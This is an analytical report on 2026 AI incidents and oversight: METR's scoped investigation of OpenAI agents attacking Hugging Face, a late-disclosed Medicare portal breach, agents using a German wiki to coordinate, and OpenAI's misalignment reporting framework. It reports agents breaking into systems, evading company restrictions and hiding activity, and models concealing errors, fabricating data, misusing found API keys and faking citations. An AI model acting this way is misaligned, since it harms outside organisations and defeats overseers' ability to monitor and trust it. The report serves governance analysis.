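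The investigators also relied on OpenAI's word for several facts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence to the contrary. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that ran it, so agents could have altered old messages before anyone saved them. METR thought this unlikely but couldn't check, because it had no transcripts from those last days.

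### What the scope left out

The investigation formally covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator rights over the package server that day, and the last because no meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place afterwards. METR had no mandate to check whether the first date was right. Nearly everything METR read dated from 7 July or later, which is presumably why some accounts give 7 July as the start. METR saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the server on 6 July, and accepted OpenAI's assurance that it was missing no critical steps.

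OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, so the investigation's scope excluded the first several weeks. It also excluded the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's systems and any attacks they made on other organisations through the same message board.

The decisions to let the tests continue on 27 June and to restart them on 7 July were outside the investigation's scope, although they fell within the period it covered. METR had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. It therefore records the restart but does not examine who approved it or what they knew. METR interviewed nine people in depth, all of them researchers, and asked them about the agents' behaviour and the data.

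The agreement also left out three subjects from METR's published list: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to these questions would probably be the most useful to a safety committee deciding what OpenAI may train next. METR also could not investigate whether the research model might contribute to commercial products, for instance by generating training data for them.

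All this counts as selective scoping, whatever OpenAI's motive, but the case against OpenAI is weaker than that label might suggest. METR listed the exclusions prominently, and OpenAI gave reasons for the dates. The investigation had only six days, so a wider scope could have made the answers less thorough. OpenAI also published its own account of the events in May and June, including some embarrassing details.

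The public still has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the tests continue, with no independent check. METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI wrote there that the outside assessment had "informed its own analysis", which readers could easily take to mean that METR had endorsed the whole account. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser.

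### The dismissal of three safety employees

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the attack. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

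OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the statement from the Wall Street Journal, whose sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond this and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

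The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, one of OpenAI's expert councils. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak gave more detail in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote that someone at OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but had not specified what he had said or when, and had put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added.

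According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni described a similar conversation, in which the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case seems to be about something else. According to the letter, she had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

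A press leak complicates the dispute. The Information, a technology news site, had published an article about supposed new model designs that would make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they were not the source and did not know who was. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for such designs. They also said nobody at OpenAI had asked them about a rumour involving a shared board-level memo, and that they had not told the media about their dismissals.

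OpenAI's research leaders publicly answered the letter on 9 October, although it had gone to bodies with an oversight role. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints their statement, which does not mention the Information article. The statement refers to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" but does not identify the breach.

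The three believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of their safety work. Korbak pointed to his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni wrote that they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three had criticised OpenAI or AI development in public, and OpenAI dismissed them at about the same time. These facts make their suspicion understandable but don't prove it. OpenAI's claim of a further breach is also hard to assess, because the company has given no details.

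Both accounts could be partly right. The letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. An employee could then do what his manager expected and still break a rule that someone later wrote down or interpreted more strictly. Whether a disclosure to METR counts as a leak depends on what OpenAI had authorised at the time, and neither side has published the policy or the messages that would show this.

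### How unclear rules cut an outsider's information

The investigators found their conversations with OpenAI staff valuable. One researcher helped them check that 18.8 million other entries on the package server contained no messages they had missed. Another said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why they were willing to follow each other's orders. Several researchers told them that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, before the period the investigation covered.

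Suppose that METR returns after the dismissals with the same contract, so it can still request datasets and interview staff. It asks a researcher whether the agents have done anything similar before. He knows of a case in May, but he isn't sure whether he may discuss events outside the agreed dates, and a colleague has just lost his job over contact with METR. He suggests that METR ask the legal department. METR doesn't know that the May records exist, so it never asks for them and learns less than it would have before the dismissals, even though OpenAI hasn't refused any request.

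Outside investigators are particularly vulnerable to this because they don't know what to request until someone tells them what exists. Board committees face a similar risk. According to the letter, Balesni had discussed his work with board members. A committee with hardly any staff of its own may depend on such informal conversations to learn what management leaves out of its papers.

There is little evidence so far that this has happened at OpenAI. The former employees warn that colleagues have become afraid to speak, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes Wang's warning that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". But they no longer work there, and nobody has published a survey of current employees. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations.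 Any chilling effect would be hard to see from outside because it would consist of conversations that don't take place.

AI companies have a legitimate reason to control these contacts. CNA notes that they worry evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, not to give them unlimited freedom to talk. Clear rules would protect the company's secrets and let staff know what they can safely say.

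### METR's access after the dismissals

Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would assess the company's models and safeguards from the inside.

METR's main task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let METR test versions of the model from different stages of the run, read records of its behaviour and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system.

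This access is in some ways deeper than METR had in August, when it could not question the main model, but it is less than METR wanted. In October METR had proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee doing similar work. Mother Jones found that OpenAI had acknowledged, in a footnote to its announcement, that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also called the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

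The rules on talking to staff are now more explicit, at least for Apollo Research, another of the four assessors. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

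Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These rules remove some of the guesswork for staff, but they also make it harder for an employee to raise a problem that management has overlooked or would rather not discuss, because OpenAI may have to be involved before the employee and Apollo can discuss it properly.

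It is unclear how far the same rules bind METR. If they had applied in August, METR would have needed OpenAI's confirmation, or proof of its own, before publishing what researchers told it about the message boards in May. OpenAI would probably have confirmed the account, because it had already discussed those boards at Black Hat. METR might have found it harder to confirm a less flattering disclosure.

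The new work also has a different purpose from the August investigation. METR is examining one training run and, if the second agreement goes ahead, the monitoring system. If OpenAI's agents attack another company from a different part of its systems, METR will presumably need a new agreement before it can investigate, as it did in July.

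## Incidents OpenAI reported late or left out

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had already disclosed it. In May and June 2026, before the period METR studied, OpenAI's agents also turned a German wiki into a message board and broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI told the Australian government about the break-in 83 days after it happened. It acknowledged the wiki incident only after outside researchers published an account of it.

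### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website where researchers look up aggregate statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. It lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without logging in. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government rated the impact as low.

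On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled a timeline from them. The dates below are Australian. Some reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
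|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI had an internal written record by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate and took the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | 92 |
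| 24 September | The government announced it publicly | 97 |

The detection and documentation delays together came to at most 54 days. The documents show only that OpenAI had a written record by 12 August, so outsiders can't tell how long each one lasted. The notice delay was at least 29 days. The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in early 2026, learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

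Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI had written anything about the breach. OpenAI found it during a retrospective review of its agents' activity, which began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI might not have looked without that attack. The Australian side had not noticed the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

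### Why a 15-day deadline would have changed little

Some reporting laws give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If such a deadline had applied here, and OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, it would have had to notify Services Australia by 27 August (day 69), 14 days earlier than it did (day 83). The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the 15 days would have started only on 12 August.

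If OpenAI's staff recognised the breach some days before they recorded it, the deadline would have saved a little more time, but it could not have shortened the weeks when nobody at the company had noticed. For a company that never went back through its old logs, the deadline period would never begin. To shorten the time before a breach is noticed, a rule would have to cover how closely a company watches its agents and how soon it reviews their records.

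By early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Kwon told the inquiry the search went back to November 2025. The earliest case OpenAI has published dates from October 2025, before the period searched.

The deadline might not have applied to this breach. California's mandatory reporting did not cover the much larger attack on Hugging Face, and a breach with no known harm would be even less likely to qualify. Services Australia concluded in a briefing for its minister that the breach had no regulatory implications.

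### OpenAI's month of silence

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Kwon gave the inquiry the same explanation, apologised, and said the company had learned that it was better to notify people early with partial information. He was right to concede this. Some checking is reasonable, because a false report would waste the recipient's time, but the notice was a five-paragraph email that described one flaw and offered a briefing, and OpenAI could have sent most of it in August.

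OpenAI also had at least one good opportunity to raise the breach in person. Sam Altman met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report summarised in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 am to a Services Australia address for security tips from the public. The email explained what the model had done, so the company did not conceal the break-in, but its use of the term "security vulnerability" probably affected how the agency responded. The agency's staff spent the first days checking whether the flaw existed, as is normal for a tip about a weakness in one's own software. A phone call saying that an OpenAI agent had been inside a government server might have reached senior people sooner.

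### The government's own delay

The remaining nine days were mostly the government's responsibility. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, the same day. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute for another four days.

On 19 September a member of Gallagher's staff asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, whether he had involved the institute. He had not, and replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem but that he would be happy to contact the institute the following week. The staff member suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald that same day.

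Expert bodies often miss incidents this way, and it can happen without bad faith. McDonald's team treated the event as a cybersecurity problem, and its procedure for those evidently did not include telling the people who study AI. But OpenAI knew the intruder was its own model and could have written to the institute directly. Kwon promised that the company would use more of the right channels in future.

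The messages also show that others besides the company may try to control publication. On 18 September McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to release anything about the breach without "mutual agreement". Staff in the minister's office worried that the company would announce it first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach six days later and called the company's delay unacceptable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he also said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

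The first public account was incomplete. Albanese named three other websites that OpenAI's agents might have visited, and Marles said those visits appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state government websites. An expert body that formed its view in September would have needed to revise it two weeks later.

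### The German wiki

OpenAI was slow to tell the people affected in the Medicare case. It did not intend to disclose the wiki episode publicly as a separate incident.

DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade when agents began filling it with messages in late May. The agents exchanged ways to complete their tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents made backups and told each other where to find them. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale and three colleagues found the messages in late August and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. They counted roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

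About half the usernames, such as "OpenAIResearcher", alluded to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This was good circumstantial evidence of a connection to OpenAI, and the company confirmed it on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. The researchers had only the messages. They pointed out that the agents' reasoning would reveal much more about their motives, and only OpenAI is likely to have it.

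Reuters reported the story alongside the researchers' findings. Two people told the news agency that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI has not disputed that it knew about the wiki and did not disclose it. Four others said that attempts to widen an internal inquiry had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had obstructed an investigation, and Reuters did not name its sources, so the claim of obstruction remains unproven.

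OpenAI gave several reasons for its silence. It first told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so would not have belonged in a report on it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. It later added that the activity "didn't amount to a security incident" and resembled behaviour it had already reported, in the words of a Reuters article that NDTV carried.

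### How a definition sets the scope

Each of these reasons is defensible by itself. A report on one attack can't cover everything, and no one has to break into a wiki that anyone may edit. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, did regard some of the agents' activity as attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed this. Companies also don't need to announce every repetition of a known fault.

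Together, though, the reasons exclude nearly everything an outside panel would want to know about the episode. OpenAI had not authorised its agents to run a message board on somebody else's website, so this was an incident in the sense used here, but in OpenAI's terms it was a minor variation on something familiar. If the company had promised a panel a full list of its security incidents that summer, it could have left out the wiki without breaking that promise.

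The argument from resemblance is the weakest of the three, because a panel learns something important when a known behaviour appears in a new place, particularly on the open internet, where outsiders have to clean up after it. Knowing about the wiki would also have helped METR, whose agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Thousands of messages on a public site several weeks earlier were strong evidence that it was.

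Legal definitions gave OpenAI little reason to act differently. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit new California and EU requirements. But the EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident does not clearly fit either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted. OpenAI did send the European Commission an official report about the wiki, according to a Ukrainian summary of Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). The report's date is unclear, so the company may have sent it only after the researchers went public.

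Three US agencies published a broader definition in voluntary guidance in October. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that it covers significant actions an agent takes without instruction that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The wiki would almost certainly have qualified, because the agents were discussing how to evade OpenAI's restrictions.

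### The framework of 16 September

OpenAI admitted on 5 September that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and promised new rules within weeks. It published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. This covers a model that hides a mistake as well as one that breaks into a server, so the wiki would no longer be excluded just because it involved no security breach.

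Any OpenAI employee can start the process by flagging a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside OpenAI and whether to disclose it. According to The Indian Express, those teams' senior leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation. They assign it to one of three tracks.

| Track | Cases it covers | Target for publication |
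|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, generally ones that involve third parties | None fixed |

OpenAI can publish a first notice before it has finished investigating. It can also hold back details for legal or security reasons, or to give another organisation time to fix a flaw. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that an employee who thinks a case should be public and is overruled may take it to senior leadership. A published report describes what happened, any harm it caused and how OpenAI discovered it.

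The new process is an improvement because any employee can start it, and OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure even when it isn't sure how much an incident matters. Previously, OpenAI tended to save several findings for one report or put them in the documentation for a new model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company describing that practice as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

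But the deadlines apply to the easier cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track with no fixed target, and the Medicare breach, which involved a foreign government, presumably would have too. Outsiders most need to hear quickly about cases like these, although there are good reasons to allow more time when another organisation has to repair its systems. Since the Medicare breach, OpenAI has said it will notify affected parties immediately. That should help the organisations whose systems its agents enter, but it does not require OpenAI to report to anyone else.

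The targets also do not help anyone detect incidents. An employee can flag an incident only after someone notices it, and on 19 June nobody had noticed the agent in the Medicare portal.

### The first six reports

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family inserted instructions into the summaries it wrote for itself to continue long tasks. In some, it instructed itself to ignore the developer's messages, and in one it wrote that it did not "answer to corporations or governments". OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another case, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models used their summaries to conceal mistakes, invent missing historical data and hide differences between versions of a source.

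Two reports concerned models that went too far in looking for information. One model was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. It searched public code for exposed API keys, which are passwords that let one program use another, and used one without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source it had been asked to consult. Another model had correctly answered a question about large lakes but needed a web page to cite. It uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that, without telling the user.

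The last two involved communication between agents. Models in separate training exercises swapped requests and answers through OpenAI's internal package server, which agents later used in the Hugging Face attack. In April 2026, agents in a group told to use only local files put a workbook on a public hosting site so that others in the group could download it.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates of the first four cases, which allow a rough comparison with the new targets. OpenAI published these cases between 38 and 114 days after discovering them, while the slower target is 12 business days, a little over two weeks. The cases arose under the old system, so OpenAI didn't break any promise, but it will have to work much faster to meet the new targets. The lakes case seems to date from October 2025. If so, it went unnoticed for about seven months,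 until 25 May 2026, which is longer than OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach.

The release left out that breach, although OpenAI had held a written record of it for at least five weeks and had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI had reasonable grounds to wait, since the agency had taken the portal offline only the previous evening. Two days later, Gallagher's staff were trying to work out from press coverage which of the three tracks their own breach belonged to.

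OpenAI warned readers that the six reports were an initial set and did not represent the full range or severity of what it knew. It also said they should not be used to judge how often models misbehave. An outside panel therefore cannot tell whether it has read most of the important cases or a small fraction of them. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. One incident can affect several organisations, but the number suggests that OpenAI had much more to report.

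### Who sees the cases OpenAI declines to publish

According to press accounts, every step in the framework takes place inside OpenAI. Employees flag cases, company teams assess them, and employees who disagree can appeal to more senior managers. OpenAI intends to consult outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators about its disclosure criteria, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Neither plan would give an outside safety panel the cases that OpenAI decides not to publish.

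Some panels might get the unpublished cases in other ways. OpenAI's board safety committee could routinely ask for the whole list, and METR might come across a few cases during its new assessment. But there is no sign that any outside panel regularly receives the unpublished cases.

OpenAI's reviewers could make a sensible decision in every case and still hide a trend. Suppose that in three months they decline to publish 30 cases, including five in which agents wrote messages on obscure websites. The five are similar, and each harms nobody and seems hardly worth a report. Someone who read all five together would probably ask why agents kept doing this. If OpenAI gave a panel even a short list, with a line on each unpublished case and the reason for not publishing it, the panel could see the repetition and request the full records.

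OpenAI would have reasons to resist. A frank record of what failed and when staff knew can help prevent the next incident, but Hoefer points out that it could be equally useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. California's lawsuit against OpenAI makes this more than a theoretical concern. A confidential list would keep unfixed security flaws from the public, so the risk of exposing them is a poor reason to withhold the list from a panel bound by secrecy. The legal risk is harder to address because a court might order the panel to hand over its papers.

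### Anthropic's disclosures in October

Anthropic had similar trouble noticing what its models had done. In October 2026 it disclosed that a model that was supposed to complete a practice visa form had instead found the real one on a US State Department website. The model submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August, none of which the department processed. Another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October, Hoefer reports. Anthropic thus took about two months or more to detect the tip, roughly as long as OpenAI took in the Medicare case, but then gave notice within a couple of weeks at most, while OpenAI took at least 29 days. The police criticised the whole delay. Anthropic also told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving its models and Australian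 government websites, but its late discovery of the Philadelphia tip gave the inquiry reason to ask how thoroughly it had looked.

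## Company expert councils at OpenAI and Axon

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI would be a natural recipient for reports of ChatGPT harming users, because its members study how technology affects mental health. Nothing public shows that it receives any such reports. Its one known dispute with OpenAI concerned a feature that the company had planned but not released. Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, had promised to consult its ethics board, which had a longer record of influence than OpenAI's council. Most of the board's members resigned in 2022 and accused Axon of breaking that promise.

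There seems to be no public description of OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council, one of the bodies that three dismissed safety employees addressed in their open letter in October 2026.

### What OpenAI asked of its council

OpenAI introduced the well-being council on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* listed eight members at the start. OpenAI's page later listed six, with no explanation for the change. They include Munmun De Choudhury, who studies the role of online technologies in mental health at Georgia Tech, and David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies digital ways to prevent and treat depression and anxiety. Others specialise in children and teenagers.

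The council's job is to advise, ask questions and help define what healthy interactions with AI look like. OpenAI had already consulted several members informally about parental controls. According to the company, they helped it decide which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the message parents receive when a teenager appears to be in distress. This work was useful, but it concerned the details of a feature OpenAI was going to build anyway.

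OpenAI says it remains responsible for its decisions. This means it can't blame the council for a bad one, but also that it may go ahead even if every member objects. The founding page does not require OpenAI to consult the council before announcing a product, or to explain why it rejects the council's advice.

OpenAI also works with a separate group of mental health clinicians from its Global Physician Network. They help test ChatGPT's responses in real-world situations, so they may see more of how it behaves than the council does. The council's founding page does not mention either group reviewing conversations that ended with a user coming to harm.

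### The dispute over adult mode

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that he had not warned his employees. The council had first met the week before. It is unclear whether anyone mentioned the plan at that meeting, but it seems unlikely if most of the staff didn't know the announcement was coming.

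Most of what outsiders know about the dispute that followed comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished in full or in part as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. The Journal relied on internal documents and unnamed sources. By January 2026 the council's members knew about the feature, which OpenAI called "adult mode", and had expressed strong reservations. At a meeting that month, OpenAI told them it had already decided to go ahead anyway.

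The members objected unanimously. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder reports that the council voted against the feature, but the Journal article mentions no vote, and OpenAI has not announced any procedure for holding one.

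The danger to minors depended heavily on software OpenAI was developing to predict a user's age. At one point, the software classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate it could have mistaken about 12 million of them for adults. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company's age prediction performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof.

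Nobody has established whether the council had the 12% figure in January. If it did, members could have asked OpenAI to name a maximum error rate for launch and to show them the test results. A company would find that much harder to dismiss than the argument that some teenagers would get through, which is all members could make without the figure.

OpenAI's other relevant records included staff writing about the risks of compulsive use, emotional overreliance, users moving towards more extreme material, and chats crowding out real relationships. In 2021, executives had also looked into AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on OpenAI's technology and sometimes steered players into violent sexual scenes they had not asked for. OpenAI removed the game from its platform. A council asked to advise on erotica would have benefited from reading the records of that case, but the Journal article does not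 mention anyone showing them to the council.

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode, which it had planned to release by the end of that month. It said it was prioritizing other products. The Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed, and The Decoder attributes this explanation to the company itself. The council's objection may have been among those concerns, but no published account makes the connection. The Journal article can't have caused the delay because it appeared afterwards. As of March 2026, OpenAI still intended to release adult mode eventually but had not set a new date.

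### No sign of data on actual harm

Adult mode was a planned product, so the dispute shows little about how OpenAI handles incidents. A company has to tell people about a new feature eventually. Altman had told the public about this one before the council's members could advise on it, so they already knew there was something to object to. But they would depend almost completely on OpenAI to learn of an incident, such as ChatGPT starting to give worse answers to suicidal teenagers after an update.

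There is no public evidence that the council receives complaints, statistics on users in distress, or records of conversations that went badly. The member who raised the suicides in January may have learned of them from OpenAI, but could equally have read about them, because several lawsuits had already alleged that ChatGPT contributed to harm. OpenAI said it had a plan to monitor the good and bad long-term effects of adult mode, but the Journal did not report who would see the results.

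OpenAI may well share some of this in private. Users' conversations about their mental health are highly sensitive, and the company would have good reason not to announce what it shows to outside advisers. But it could disclose what kinds of data the council receives, and how often, without revealing anything about an individual. Outsiders who read that OpenAI consulted its experts currently can't tell what information those experts saw.

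### What Axon showed its ethics board

Axon's board was in a stronger position. Its twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, provided its staff. It also published reports. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board* describes one from October 2019 that called for industry-wide regulation of automated licence plate readers. Axon sometimes followed the board's advice, keeping facial recognition off its body cameras and withdrawing a tool for collecting data from social media.

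In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a proposal to mount Tasers on drones. The members considered it for about a year. By 2022 they were weighing whether Axon should run a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The board commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers increase the use of force, and Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* calls the evidence mixed.

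In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Policing Project (2023) later published the reasons. The majority thought that police agencies too often failed to enforce their own rules, and that Axon could not properly vet the people who would fly the drones. The members knew that Axon might go ahead regardless, so they also drew up safeguards. For instance, Axon should never release a drone with an autonomous weapon, and police should need approval from legislators before using the drones.

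For this one proposal, the board had early notice, time to deliberate and staff to help. But on 2 June, days after a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a different plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places in advance and connect them to cameras that AI would constantly monitor. Axon had never asked the board about this use.

It is hard to tell how much notice the board had. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members wrote that none of them had expected the announcement, but also that they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before Axon made it. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had begged Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board, as its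 operating principles required. Friedman and perhaps a few others probably heard of the plan shortly before 2 June, too late for a proper review.

Axon could have raised the idea much earlier. Smith, its chief executive, had published a book in 2019 that described an imaginary shooting at a daycare centre, in which a drone with a Taser stops the attacker. He had therefore already made his larger ambition public when the board spent a year on a small police pilot. This is an example of selective scoping. Every document the members saw about the pilot could have been accurate and complete, and they would still have had no occasion to review the use that Axon announced.

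### What the resignations achieved

Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June 2022. The board had voted 8–4 against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had presumably supported it, which suggests the dispute was about more than whether Taser drones were a good idea. The members wrote that they had joined knowing their role was only advisory and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They objected that the company had rushed ahead and bypassed its commitment to consult them.

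Smith had defended the plan a few days earlier. According to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), he denied exploiting the shootings and argued that the public needed to discuss the idea. By 6 June he had paused it. The Markup places the pause after the resignations, but Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that the pause "wasn't enough" for most of the board, which implies that it came first. In either case, the members' protests and wider public criticism could have influenced Smith, so the resignations may only partly explain the pause.

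The effect on Axon's longer-term plans was limited.

| Date | What happened after the announcement |
|---|---|
| By 6 June 2022 | Axon paused the drone plan, and nine board members resigned |
| September 2022 | Axon introduced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council |
| January 2023 | The former members published their full reasoning on Project ION |
| April 2023 | Axon wrote that it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" equipment |
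| July 2023 | Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots |
| September 2023 | The Markup reported that the old board's reports appeared to be gone from Axon's website |

Axon had not sold a Taser drone by September 2023. Its spokesman said the idea was still in the early stages and promised "the right ethical measures" for any such technology. Axon also defended the idea with an estimate that better handheld Tasers, drones and robots together might avert up to 72% of fatal police shootings, but it did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked.

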